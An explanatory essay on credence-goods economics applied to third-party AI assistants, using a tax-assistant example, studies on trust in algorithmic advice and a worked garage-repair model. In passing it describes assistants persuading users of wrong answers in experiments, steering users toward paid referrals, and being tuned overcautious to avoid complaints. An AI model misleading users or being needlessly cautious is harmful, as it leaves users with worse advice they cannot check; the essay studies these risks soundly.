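# Credence goods theory and the market for trustworthy third-party AI assistants

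## Who stands behind an AI assistant, and what a credence good is

A credence good is a good or service that the buyer cannot judge for quality, or for fit to their needs, even after using it. Car repair is the usual example, because the driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part on the bill. Economists have studied such markets since the 1970s, mostly those for doctors, mechanics and taxi drivers. Researchers have recently applied the idea to services that run on large language models, the text-producing systems behind today's AI assistants. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) treats paid access to such a model as a credence good, and notes that the market increasingly consists of small providers with less reputation to lose. How well the description fits an AI assistant depends a good deal on who supplies it, which is often hard for users to find out.

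### From developer to operator to user

In an invented but ordinary case, a freelance translator filing taxes as a self-employed person for the first time pays $15 a month for an online tax assistant sold by a company she has never heard of. She types in questions about her home office and laptop and uploads some invoices. The assistant answers in a chat window and fills in a draft return.

At least two parties usually stand behind an AI tax assistant. A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trained the underlying general-purpose language model. The company that sells the tax assistant is the operator, which is the firm or person who builds an assistant on a model, writes its instructions and offers it to users. The operator chose the model and can switch to another at short notice. It also set the price and connected the tools, which are outside programs the model can call,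 such as a database of tax rules or a service that files returns. When the operator and the model developer are different companies, the product is a third-party assistant. ChatGPT is not one, because OpenAI runs it on its own models.

The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to the model. It is written in ordinary prose, and the operator's software places it before the conversation each time it calls the model. Users usually can't see it. The tax company might use its prompt to tell the model to discuss only taxes and to ask about dependents before estimating a refund. It could also tell the model to recommend a particular accounting firm whenever a question gets hard. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes the AI labs' own system prompts as dry and fairly straightforward, citing a line that tells Claude Opus 4.5 to omit bullet points and bold type for people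 who ask for minimal formatting. But *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports simulations in which changing the objective in a model's prompt changed how honestly it behaved as an expert seller.

Operators can direct an assistant only within limits set by the model's developer. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long statement of intended values and behavior. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, names Anthropic, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users as the parties whose wishes the model has to weigh. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, puts OpenAI's platform rules first, then the instructions of "developers", then those of users, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. OpenAI's "developers" are what Anthropic calls operators. Within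 the model developer's limits, then, the tax company's instructions generally outrank the translator's.

Operators usually pay for a model by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. The programmer Simon Willison reports in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Anthropic's constitution for Claude is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of the system prompt Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5. Text sent to the model (input) costs less than text the model produces (output). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (March 2026) listed Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at $2.50 and $15.

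Suppose one of the translator's questions uses 4,000 input tokens, most of them from the system prompt, and 1,000 output tokens. At those prices, ignoring discounts for repeated text, the answer costs the operator 4.5 cents on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.5 cents on GPT-5.4. The translator pays $15 a month either way, but the operator would save $20,000 over a million such questions by using GPT-5.4.

She would have trouble finding out which model she is getting, as even professional programmers have. In March 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI coding assistant, released a model under its own name, Composer 2. Users spotted references to Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor vice president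 added that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training.

The arrangement was legitimate. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called the deal an authorized commercial partnership. Moonshot also said that Cursor reached the model through Fireworks AI's platform. Three companies were therefore behind one coding assistant, and its customers knew only one of them by name. Cursor sets its own prices. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the successor, Composer 2.5, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, alongside subscriptions that start at $20 a month.

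The instructions are as hard to see as the model. Lawfare reports that Anthropic shares the system prompts of its own products while other labs keep theirs private. A small operator also has a commercial reason to keep its prompt private, since a rival could quickly copy a good one.

Payments from third parties can also be hidden from the user. If an accounting firm or a lender pays the tax company for each referral, the assistant's recommendation can read the same as an unpaid one. OpenAI has publicly committed never to use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, but *Our approach to the Model Spec* words this as a promise about first-party deployments like ChatGPT. The promise doesn't cover a system prompt that another company writes for an OpenAI model.

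The invoices go to the operator, probably to whichever company hosts the model, and perhaps to the makers of the connected tools. A privacy policy may describe what each of them does with the data, but the translator has no practical way to check.

She does see an answer, often a confident one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that ordinary web search gives a user documents to compare, whereas an assistant often presents a finished answer before it shows any sources. In the paper's example, an assistant cites "the agency's official notice" for an application deadline without providing the notice, so the user has something that sounds like evidence but nothing to check.

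*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) argues that users place trust in both an assistant and the people who develop it. According to the paper, a user needs evidence about competence and about whether the interests of everyone involved align with the user's own. A third-party assistant complicates this because the people behind it belong to separate companies. The translator might have decent grounds for trusting the model developer, whose name she knows from the news, but none for trusting the operator.

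### Search goods, experience goods and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted products by when buyers find out what they have bought, a distinction he restated in *Advertising as Information* (1974). Consumers can determine a search quality, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before they buy. They learn an experience quality, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only afterward. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, with repair services as a typical example.

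Karni returned to the subject decades later in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020). The paper traces the problem to the seller having expertise that the customer lacks, and to it being cheaper for one seller to do both the diagnosis and the work. The person who says what is wrong therefore also profits from fixing it. The customer can usually tell afterward whether the service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary.

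The timing matters because it determines how much power buyers have over sellers. Nelson's reasoning about advertising applies here too. A shopper catches a false claim about a dress before paying, so the seller gains little from making it. A false claim about the taste of tuna may sell one can, but the seller then loses the repeat purchase. With a credence good, even the threat of losing repeat purchases can fail to deter the seller. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a driver whose car needs only a motor adjustment but who gets a whole new engine. The new engine gives the driver no extra benefit, but the driver cannot perceive the difference and may well return to the same garage, satisfied. Economists distinguish several ways of exploiting such customers: undertreatment (a service too weak for the problem), overtreatment (a costlier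 service than the problem calls for) and overcharging (billing for a costlier service than the seller supplied).

The term "credence good" has two senses, and both apply to AI assistants. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) distinguish them in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. In one strand of research, buyers do not know what they need but do notice how well things turn out, like the driver with the repaired car. In the other, buyers know exactly what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with organic food, low-emission electricity and dolphin-safe tuna. The translator has both problems. Like the driver, she does not know what she needs, in her case which deductions apply to her, though a tax return gives much less clear feedback than a repaired car. She also wants her invoices kept private and, like the tuna buyer, cannot observe whether she is getting what she wants.

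Tuna, an example in both Nelson's paper and the later literature, has qualities of all three kinds. The price and size of the can are search qualities, the taste is an experience quality, and the fishing method is a credence quality. Most goods are mixed in this way, so the three categories do not sort whole products neatly. A product is called a credence good when attributes that nobody can check make up a large part of what the buyer is paying for.

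The tax assistant is a bundle too. The translator can read the price and the list of supported forms before she subscribes. Within a week she knows whether it is quick and whether its explanations make sense to her. She may never learn whether the return claimed everything she was entitled to. Since she cannot check this herself, she may assume that a fluent, friendly assistant is also a competent one. Manzini and colleagues cite research in which human-like behavior in machines inspired trust and may even have made up for low reliability.

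Whether something is a credence good also depends on the buyer. A patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out, and for that patient the credence problem may disappear. They mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. That fits the idea that informed patients get less unnecessary surgery, although doctors' families may differ from other people in more ways than knowledge. Similarly, an accountant who used the tax assistant could check the return line by line. The translator could hire an accountant to check hers, but the fee might well cancel out whatever the assistant saved her.

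### Hidden quality and hidden action

The translator has to worry about both hidden quality and hidden action. Hidden quality is what the operator was already like when she signed up, including whether anyone there understood tax law, whether they had tested the assistant on real returns, and whether they were careful people. Hidden action is what the operator does once it has her money, such as switching to a cheaper model in the middle of tax season or adding a line to the system prompt after a lender offers a commission.

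The pair is a slight variation on a standard distinction in economics. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, distinguishes hidden action from hidden information. He illustrates hidden action with the physician, whose diligence the patient cannot check, and hidden information with life insurance, among other examples. Some applicants know that they are likely to die young, but the insurer cannot tell which ones, so at a single premium the high-risk applicants buy more insurance and the low-risk ones buy less. With an AI assistant, the seller rather than the buyer has the hidden information, and the corresponding danger is adverse selection among operators, in which bad sellers enter the market and good ones leave because quality is hidden.

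Arrow's hidden information is broader than hidden quality, since it also covers people who learn something on the job and then act on it, like a mechanic who has just looked under the hood. The customer may watch the whole repair and still not know whether it was the right one. Timing helps identify such cases. The mechanic learns about the fault after the customer arrives, and the customer worries about what the mechanic will do with that knowledge, so the problem is the mechanic's conduct rather than what kind of mechanic this is. Chiu and Karni draw a similar line between George Akerlof's 1970 work, which dealt with hidden characteristics, and Darby and Karni's 1973 paper, which dealt with a seller who both assesses the need and supplies the service.

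Arrow notes that hidden action is a problem only when the outcome depends partly on other causes, since otherwise the buyer could infer the action from the result. Taxes easily meet this condition. A disappointing refund may come from bad advice, or just from the client earning more that year and paying too little tax in advance.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem may do little for the other. An examiner can run a hundred sample returns through the assistant before launch and learn a lot about its quality, but much less about the operator's later conduct. The operator can replace the model or rewrite the prompt overnight, for every user at once, without visibly changing the chat window. The threat of a fine may keep a capable operator honest, but it does not give an unqualified operator expertise in tax law. It might, however, persuade that operator to leave the business.

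Much of the theory of credence goods considers only experts' conduct. Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge that experts may differ in ability without disclosing it, and that customers may be unable to observe how much effort goes into a diagnosis, but they set both problems aside as less specific to credence goods. The experts in their main model always find the fault but may not deal honestly with the customer. That simplification suits licensed physicians better than operators of AI assistants, because anyone with a developer account and a credit card can become an operator.

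## Which qualities of an assistant stay hidden after use

Calling an AI assistant a credence good amounts to four claims: users can't judge its quality before they use it, they still can't judge it afterward, the operator knows more than they do, and the operator can profit from knowing more. Each claim is true of only some of an assistant's qualities. The second claim matters most, because if users could judge quality after use, an assistant would be an ordinary experience good.

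### Seven attributes and two senses

The two senses of "credence good" fit different attributes of an assistant. In the repair sense, the user doesn't know what she needs. In what *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) calls the "label" sense, she can't tell whether she got what she wanted.

Dulleck and colleagues point out that a better wine is always worth more to the drinker, whereas a repair brings no further benefit once it is good enough. Similarly, if the translator asks whether a train ticket to a client is deductible, a cheap model and an expensive one may well both correctly answer "yes".

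The table sorts seven attributes of an assistant by kind and by sense.

| Attribute | What the user can observe | Kind of quality | Sense of "credence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds until the answer appears | Experience | Neither |
| Tone | Every reply | Experience | Neither |
| Working code | Whether it runs and passes the tests at hand | Experience, but credence for rare failures | Label |
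| Factual accuracy | Only the claims she looks up | Experience where checking is cheap, otherwise credence | Label |
| Medical or legal advice | An outcome, often late and with several causes | Credence | Repair, often label as well |
| Loyalty | The recommendation, but not who paid for it | Credence | Label |
| Data handling | A privacy policy | Credence | Label |

A free trial turns speed and tone into search qualities, since the user can then inspect them before paying. Medical advice is the closest match to car repair. A user with a rash doesn't know whether she needs a cream, a blood test or nothing at all, and many rashes clear up whatever she does, so she can learn little about the quality of the advice from her recovery.

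Loyalty here means the assistant recommends what suits the user rather than what earns the operator money. Data handling is the clearest label case of the seven qualities, because the conversation looks the same to the user whether the operator deletes the translator's invoices or sells them.

### Before use

Independent testing is the best reason to doubt that users are ignorant before they buy. For example, the firm Artificial Analysis compares leading models on a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test has 3,000 open-answer questions and gives separate scores for accuracy and "hallucination rate". The hallucination rate measures guessing. It is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, instead of declining to answer, out of all those it fails to answer correctly.

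Leading models differ widely on this measure. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate at 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists 4% for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and its Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

Suppose two assistants each know the answers to 70 of a user's 100 questions. The first has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gives about one wrong answer and declines to answer the other 29 questions. The second has a rate of 51%, so it gives about 15 wrong answers. A user who can't check the answers sees only that the first assistant answered 71 questions and the second answered 85, and may well prefer the second even though it guesses more often.

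The translator could learn about models from their published scores, but those scores are for particular effort settings, and the operator of the assistant she is buying may not disclose the model or the setting. A model's score may also be a poor guide to what a user gets out of it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on whether people notice errors in such assistants. They cite a medical study in which lay people using leading models identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did on their own, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources.

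People may overrate algorithms' advice before they buy it. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) sold participants stock-price forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and peers. Participants were willing to pay the most for the algorithms' forecasts, although these were no better than the others.

Partial disclosure can help users a lot. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had participants do prediction tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and let them hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Participants who saw each system's accuracy score, but not a second score for its data quality, avoided many of the bad systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.

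Even with full information, participants did not make ideal choices. In the market with the most bad systems, those who saw both scores handed over only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned about a fifth less than they could have by always delegating.

The claim that consumers don't know an assistant's quality before they use it is therefore only partly true. Even if it were entirely true, it wouldn't make assistants credence goods, because a shopper also doesn't know how an unfamiliar brand of tuna tastes before trying it. In the market that Erlei and colleagues simulate, consumers learn a system's quality after using it, so it is strictly a market for experience goods.

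### After use

Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, tested whether people can learn an adviser's quality by using it. They asked 1,263 people to guess the number of dots in each of 16 images, which held between 942 and 3,084 dots. Participants had 60 seconds per guess, too little time to count. For each image, they made a guess, saw an algorithm's estimate, and then revised their guess. The closer each guess was to the true number, the more they earned.

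The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges of the image and scaled up the average. The experimenters had packed the dots more densely toward the center, so the estimates were consistently too low. One group of participants got only the estimate. Other groups also got an explanation of the method, the correct number after each round, or both.

Participants with no extra help never learned to discount the advice. In all 16 rounds, their revised guesses were on average closer to the algorithm's number than their first guesses. The revised guesses were off from the true number by a factor of about 2.5 (geometric mean). For participants who saw the correct answer after each round, the factor was 1.6. For those who received only an explanation of the algorithm, it was 3.5, partly because some entered absurdly low numbers. Biermann and colleagues conclude only that explaining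 the algorithm did not help.

One problem with this result is that following the advice was often sensible. In 14 of the 16 rounds, the algorithm came closer to the truth than the average first guess of the group without help. A less serious objection is that the experimenters produced the result by withholding the answers. They reply that participants could compare the advice with their own guesses 16 times, and a few wrote afterward that the algorithm's numbers seemed too low.

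By contrast, in the group that learned the correct answers, people's first guesses beat the algorithm in 14 of the 16 rounds. This suggests that people without feedback partly lacked a sense of how well they could do on their own. Feedback also gave people the true count for the last image, which is a decent starting point for the next, so the improvement didn't come only from learning about the algorithm.

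The 2025 version of the paper moves the credence-good claim to an appendix and adds the caveat that it depends heavily on the task. Both changes seem right, because the experiment shows that people can still be unable to judge advice after repeated use, but not how often this happens with real assistants.

A conversation gives the user more evidence than a bare number does, because the user may notice the assistant contradicting itself or reasoning badly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether this evidence helps. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time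 with others.

In the third of the four experiments, the final conversation was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. About half of the 203 students who held conversations learned the correct answer after each one. In that half, 67% gave in to the assistant that had always been right before, compared with 21% for the assistant that had always been wrong.

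Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment without feedback ended with questions that students were unsure about. On those questions, the assistant with the perfect record persuaded 90% of the students, and the one with the hopeless record persuaded 89%.

Some students in that earlier experiment partly noticed the difference. They rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often than the always-wrong one, but they followed both equally in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues also found that trust in the assistants tended to start high and to fall only with evidence of errors. If they are right, users who can't judge an assistant's quality will keep trusting it as much as they did at first.

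It is somewhat reassuring that people who know a subject are harder to fool. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when participants were 90% confident in the opposite view, the assistant was about 17 percentage points less persuasive arguing for a false answer than for a true one. At 50% confidence, the gap was about one point. This protects an accountant who uses the tax assistant much better than it protects the translator, who subscribed because she doesn't know the rules.

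The experiments also differ from ordinary use. The assistants were instructed to persuade, the conversations were short, and the models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, are now old. An assistant that isn't trying to persuade might reveal its mistakes more readily, but a newer model may be better at making them sound plausible.

Students who had received feedback and dealt with the always-wrong assistant had good reason to suspect a problem, but they could not identify the cause. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. Similarly, if the translator caught her assistant recommending an overpriced accountant, she could not tell from the recommendation alone whether the model was weak or a commission had made it disloyal.

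### Rare failures and missing audits

Whether users learn anything from using an assistant therefore depends on feedback, which Jones and colleagues expect to be scarce in practice. Feedback may come late, reflect many causes besides the advice, or never come.

Faults in code can also stay hidden after use, although a crash is easy to see. Suppose an assistant writes a billing function that goes wrong on one input in 10,000. A programmer who tries it on 200 random inputs has a 98% chance of seeing no failure. To have a 95% chance of catching the fault, she would need about 30,000 random tests, or the luck or skill to think of the right unusual case. If the same assistant wrote the tests, they may miss that case too.

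Whether she discovers the fault depends partly on how often she uses the function. A company that runs it 10,000 times a day will encounter the fault about once a day, so for that company the code's reliability is an experience quality. A shopkeeper who sends 20 invoices a week would take almost ten years on average to encounter it. Even then, the shopkeeper could notice a crash but might never notice an invoice that is two dollars short. Whether code is a credence good therefore depends on how rarely it fails, how often the buyer runs it, and how noticeable the failure is.

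Tax advice follows the same pattern but is tested far less often. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the translator that she can deduct the whole cost of a laptop she also uses privately, and suppose the tax authority audits one return in a hundred. Of a hundred users given this advice, one learns that it was wrong, perhaps years later. The other 99 hear nothing and may assume the advice was right.

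The opposite mistake, missing a deduction, is even harder to detect. The user pays too much tax, and an audit is less likely to reveal this because nothing on the return points to the missing claim. An operator that wanted to avoid complaints would therefore benefit from making its assistant too cautious, though a user who cares about her refund would want it to be accurate.

### Checking the answers

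Most of these qualities are not strictly hidden. The translator could read the tax code or pay an accountant to check the assistant's answer. According to Dulleck and colleagues, some economists define credence goods as goods whose qualities are expensive to judge even after purchase. On that definition, the important question is how much checking costs compared with what it saves.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this choice for an employee who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. If she checks and finds an error, she redoes the task. Her chance of ending up with a correct result after handing it over is then

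a + (1 − a) × c × w

where a is the chance that the AI system gets the task right, c is the chance that she catches an error, and w is the chance that she gets the task right herself. In their illustrative example the AI system succeeds 65% of the time and the employee 75%. She therefore has to catch about 38% of its errors before delegating becomes as reliable as doing the job herself.

She may still rationally delegate without checking anything. Doing so lowers her chance of success by ten percentage points but saves her the whole job. Huang and colleagues show that a tiny difference in people's ability to check can make them switch from one way of working to another. Under their model, an accountant might check every line of the tax assistant's work, while a client who knows slightly too little to check it might check nothing.

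Operators can make checking easier. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues review, people relied less on wrong answers when the assistant cited its sources, but explanations without sources could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. General warnings that the assistant can make mistakes had little effect. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though only a few studies have tried them.

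Another easy check is to ask a second assistant, much as a car owner might ask a second mechanic. Economists have also modeled how second opinions affect mechanics' honesty. The check helps less if both assistants make the same mistakes.

Suppose the translator puts yes-or-no questions to two assistants, each wrong 10% of the time, and accepts an answer only when they agree. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%. About 1.2% of the answers she accepts are wrong, compared with 10% if she relied on one assistant.

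Now suppose that whenever one assistant is wrong, the other makes the same mistake 60% of the time. Both are right on 86% of questions and both are wrong on 6%, so 6.5% of the answers she accepts are wrong. The assistants also agree on 92% of questions instead of 82%, so the check looks more reassuring to the translator even though it is weaker.

Two assistants are especially likely to make the same errors when they run on the same model, and the user may not know that they share one. Different models could also repeat the same outdated tax rule if they learned it from the same web pages. The tax authority's own guidance or a conventional calculator would be a better check because it works differently.

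A second assistant may be more useful for testing loyalty than accuracy. Even if two operators use the same model, they probably have different sponsors, so a recommendation that only one assistant makes deserves suspicion. A second assistant doesn't help with checking how the first handles data, and uploading the invoices again gives another company a copy.

### What the operator knows and gains

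Unlike a mechanic who has looked under the hood, the operator of the tax assistant probably hasn't read the translator's question and may know no more tax law than she does. Blanchard and colleagues discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave misleading information although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal held the airline responsible, but an error like this can easily happen without anyone at the company knowing.

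The user and the operator may be equally unable to tell whether a single answer is accurate. But the operator knows more about the assistant as a whole, including which model it pays for, what the system prompt contains, who pays commissions and, at least in part, where the invoices go. The user lacks this information and needs it to judge the assistant's loyalty and data handling.

The operator can also learn more about accuracy than its users can. If 10,000 users receive the bad advice about laptops and the tax authority audits one tax return in a hundred, about 100 of them find out. Each knows of only one case, which might be unusual, but an operator that collects their complaints can see a pattern. It can also hire an accountant to grade a sample of answers and spread the cost over all its subscribers. A careless operator may do neither, and then it knows no more about accuracy than its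 users do.

The translator pays the same $15 a month whatever she receives, so the operator gains nothing by selling her more service than she needs, but it can profit by supplying less. At the earlier figures of 4.5 and 2.5 cents a question, the cheaper model saves the operator $1 on a subscriber who asks 50 questions in a month.

Ignoring other costs, the operator's margin on her subscription rises from $12.75 to $13.75. The switch raises total profit unless more than about 7% of subscribers leave because of it. More than that might leave if the cheaper model were noticeably slower or ruder, but if it only missed a few more deductions, hardly anyone would know they had a reason to leave. The cheaper model may, however, be just as good at taxes, in which case the switch harms nobody.

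Users' satisfaction is a weak safeguard because it depends on the qualities they can see. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose cars using either a language model or traditional search. Participants found the language model more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Jones and colleagues found that assistants that flattered people in their opening message were more likely to win them over, although the experiment was not designed to prove that flattery was the cause. An operator that adjusts its assistant to raise satisfaction and renewals, which it can observe, may improve only the tone of the tax advice.

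## Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging in the standard model

Whether an expert gains by cheating a less informed customer depends on the expert's prices and on what the customer can prove afterward. Most economists who study the question now start from the 2006 model of Dulleck and Kerschbamer, who wanted to explain why earlier models that looked alike had reached contradictory results. They traced the contradictions to a few assumptions that differed between the models and were often left implicit.

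### One garage and two repairs

A customer's car won't start, and she doesn't know whether the problem is minor or major. It is major with probability h. A garage can supply a cheap treatment, which costs the garage c_L and fixes only a minor problem, or an expensive treatment, which costs it c_H and fixes either problem. A working car is worth v to her and a broken one is worth nothing. Each diagnosis costs her d in time and fees.

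The garage first posts two prices, p_L for the cheap treatment and p_H for the expensive one. The car owner sees the prices and decides whether to bring in the car. The garage then diagnoses the problem, always correctly, and recommends a treatment. If the owner accepts, the garage does the work and sends a bill. Unless something prevents it, the garage can bill for a treatment it did not supply.

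The table shows what the customer gets out of the visit before she pays.

| | Her problem is minor | Her problem is major |
|---|---|---|
| She gets the cheap treatment | v | 0 (undertreatment) |
| She gets the expensive treatment | v (overtreatment) | v |

The consumer is satisfied in three of the table's four cases. The exception is undertreatment, so it is the only one she can detect. Overcharging isn't in the table because it concerns the bill rather than the treatment.

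For a laboratory version of the model, Dulleck and colleagues chose v = 10, c_L = 2, c_H = 6, h = 0.5 and d = 0. If the customer stays away, she and the garage each get 1.6, the value of whatever else they could do with their time and money. A garage that always supplied the right treatment would spend 4 on average to produce a value of 10, leaving a surplus of 6 for the two of them to divide.

### Four assumptions

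Dulleck and Kerschbamer's main result rests on four assumptions:

- Homogeneity: all customers have the same h and the same v.
- Commitment: a customer who has heard the recommendation has to go through with a treatment at that garage.
- Liability: the garage cannot supply the cheap treatment when the problem is major.
- Verifiability: the garage cannot charge for the expensive treatment when it supplied the cheap one.

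Their Proposition 1 states that if homogeneity and commitment hold, together with either liability or verifiability, the market solves the problem of the cheating expert without any loss of efficiency. Sellers choose prices that remove their own incentive to cheat, and every customer gets the treatment she needs.

With neither liability nor verifiability, the garage always supplies the cheap treatment and charges the higher price, and customers expect this. In the example, the cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 on average. It costs the garage 2, so the surplus falls from 6 to 3. The customer could have 1.6 by staying home, so she will pay at most 3.4. The garage wants at least 3.6, so no price suits both and the market closes.

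The market closes only because the two outside options add up to 3.2, slightly more than the 3 that trade would produce. If staying away were worth nothing, customers would keep coming and half the cars would leave the garage still broken, so a busy market is weak evidence that its sellers are honest.

### Why equal markups keep a seller honest

Suppose the treatment is verifiable, perhaps because the garage hands over the old engine. The garage can no longer overcharge, but it can still choose the wrong treatment. Its profit is p_L − c_L on a cheap treatment and p_H − c_H on an expensive one. If the two profits differ, it supplies the treatment that earns more, regardless of what the car needs.

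Each price list in the table would cost the customer 8 on average if the garage were honest.

| Prices (cheap, expensive) | Profit (cheap, expensive) | What the garage supplies | Garage's profit | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 9 | 5 and 3 | Always the cheap treatment | 5 | −2 |
| 5 and 11 | 3 and 5 | Always the expensive treatment | 5 | −1 |
| 6 and 10 | 4 and 4 | The treatment she needs | 4 | 2 |

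A customer who understands the garage's incentives accepts only the prices of 6 and 10. The garage could still attract her with a price list that gives it a reason to cheat, but it would have to charge less. In whole numbers, she would pay at most 3 to a garage that always supplies the cheap treatment and at most 8 to one that always supplies the expensive treatment. The garage would then earn a profit of only 1 or 2, so it does best by posting equal markups and earning 4.

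The general proof follows the same steps. Leave out the outside options and suppose there is only one garage, which can raise its prices until customers are just willing to come. Its profit per customer is then the whole surplus that its price list creates:

- with equal markups: v − d − c_L − h(c_H − c_L)
- with a higher markup on the expensive treatment: v − d − c_H
- with a higher markup on the cheap treatment: (1 − h)v − d − c_L

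The loss from overtreatment is the first line minus the second, (1 − h)(c_H − c_L). In the example it is 2, because half of customers have a minor problem and get a treatment that costs 4 more than the one they need. The loss from undertreatment is the first line minus the third, h(v − c_H + c_L). In the example it is 3, because the other half have a major problem and their cars stay broken, which loses 10 in value but saves 4 in costs. Since customers expect the cheating and pay less, the garage would bear these losses itself.

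The same argument holds when garages compete. A garage with unequal markups could switch to equal ones, create more surplus, and keep some of it while still offering customers a better deal. Rival garages then undercut one another until the markup on both treatments is zero and customers get the whole surplus.

A weakness of the proof is that equal markups leave the garage with nothing to gain from either cheating or honesty. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent seller provides the right treatment and that customers know this. They add that a slight dislike of cheating would have the same effect, which seems reasonable for a mechanic who meets the customer. But if the markups differ even slightly, the garage gives every customer the same treatment instead of the one they need.

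Dulleck and Kerschbamer see possible evidence of equal markups in garages that set a standard time for each job and charge the same hourly rate for every job. They also mention travel agents and insurance brokers, whose margins are similar across products.

### Liability and the flat price

Under liability without verifiability, the garage has to fix the car, but the customer can't see how. Fitting an engine the car doesn't need would only waste the garage's own money. The garage can still overcharge, though. If minor and major repairs have different prices, it will always claim that the problem was major, so customers consider only the higher price. The garage may as well post one price for both repairs.

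In the example, that price is 8. The garage spends 2 to fix a minor problem and 6 to fix a major one, so it keeps 4 on average and leaves the customer 2, the same as under verifiability. But when Dulleck and colleagues ran the experiment, liability helped roughly as the theory predicts, while verifiability hardly helped at all.

When both rules hold, the garage can neither undertreat nor overcharge, so its prices can be less precise. Any price list works if the expensive treatment earns the garage no more than the cheap one. In the example, the prices could be 6 and 10, 7 and 9, or 8 and 8. Dulleck and Kerschbamer see something similar in taxi fares. Because the meter records the distance and the passenger pays only on arrival, the driver can cheat only by taking a detour. A fixed charge per ride makes short trips more attractive to the driver, and a flat fare to the airport removes the reason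 for a detour.

### Second opinions and specialists

A flat price works only if customers have to stay after the diagnosis. Suppose competition pushes the flat price down to the average cost of 4, and each diagnosis now costs the customer 1. A new garage offers to fix minor problems only, for 2.90. A customer who tries it first pays 2.90 for the repair if her problem is minor. If it is major, she goes to a flat-price garage and pays for a second diagnosis. Including diagnosis, she pays 4.95 on average, compared with 5 if she goes straight to a flat-price garage, so she tries the new garage first. The flat-price garages soon see only major problems and have to charge 6.

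Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, showed that this process can end in specialization. Some garages treat only minor problems, at a price of 2, and others treat only major ones, at 6. Customers visit a minor-repair garage first and go to a major-repair garage if they are told that the problem is major.

The minor-repair garage stays honest because its posted price for major repairs is so high that any customer told they need one would leave. Under this arrangement, half the customers pay for two diagnoses, which raises the average cost of a repair from 5 to 5.50. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's version of the result, specialization occurs only if a diagnosis costs less than (1 − h)(c_H − c_L), which is 2 in the example. Wolinsky's real-world example was car repair, where some drivers try a backyard garage before a certified dealer.

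Cheating can survive if garages aren't free to set their prices. Suppose a regulator fixes prices at 4 and 6, and a second visit costs 0.30. If all garages were honest, nobody would pay for a second opinion, so every garage could safely call every problem major. In *Search in Credence Goods Markets*, Liu and Moriya (2025) describe this as the puzzle in Wolinsky's work, that complete honesty among identical experts can't last even when searching is almost free.

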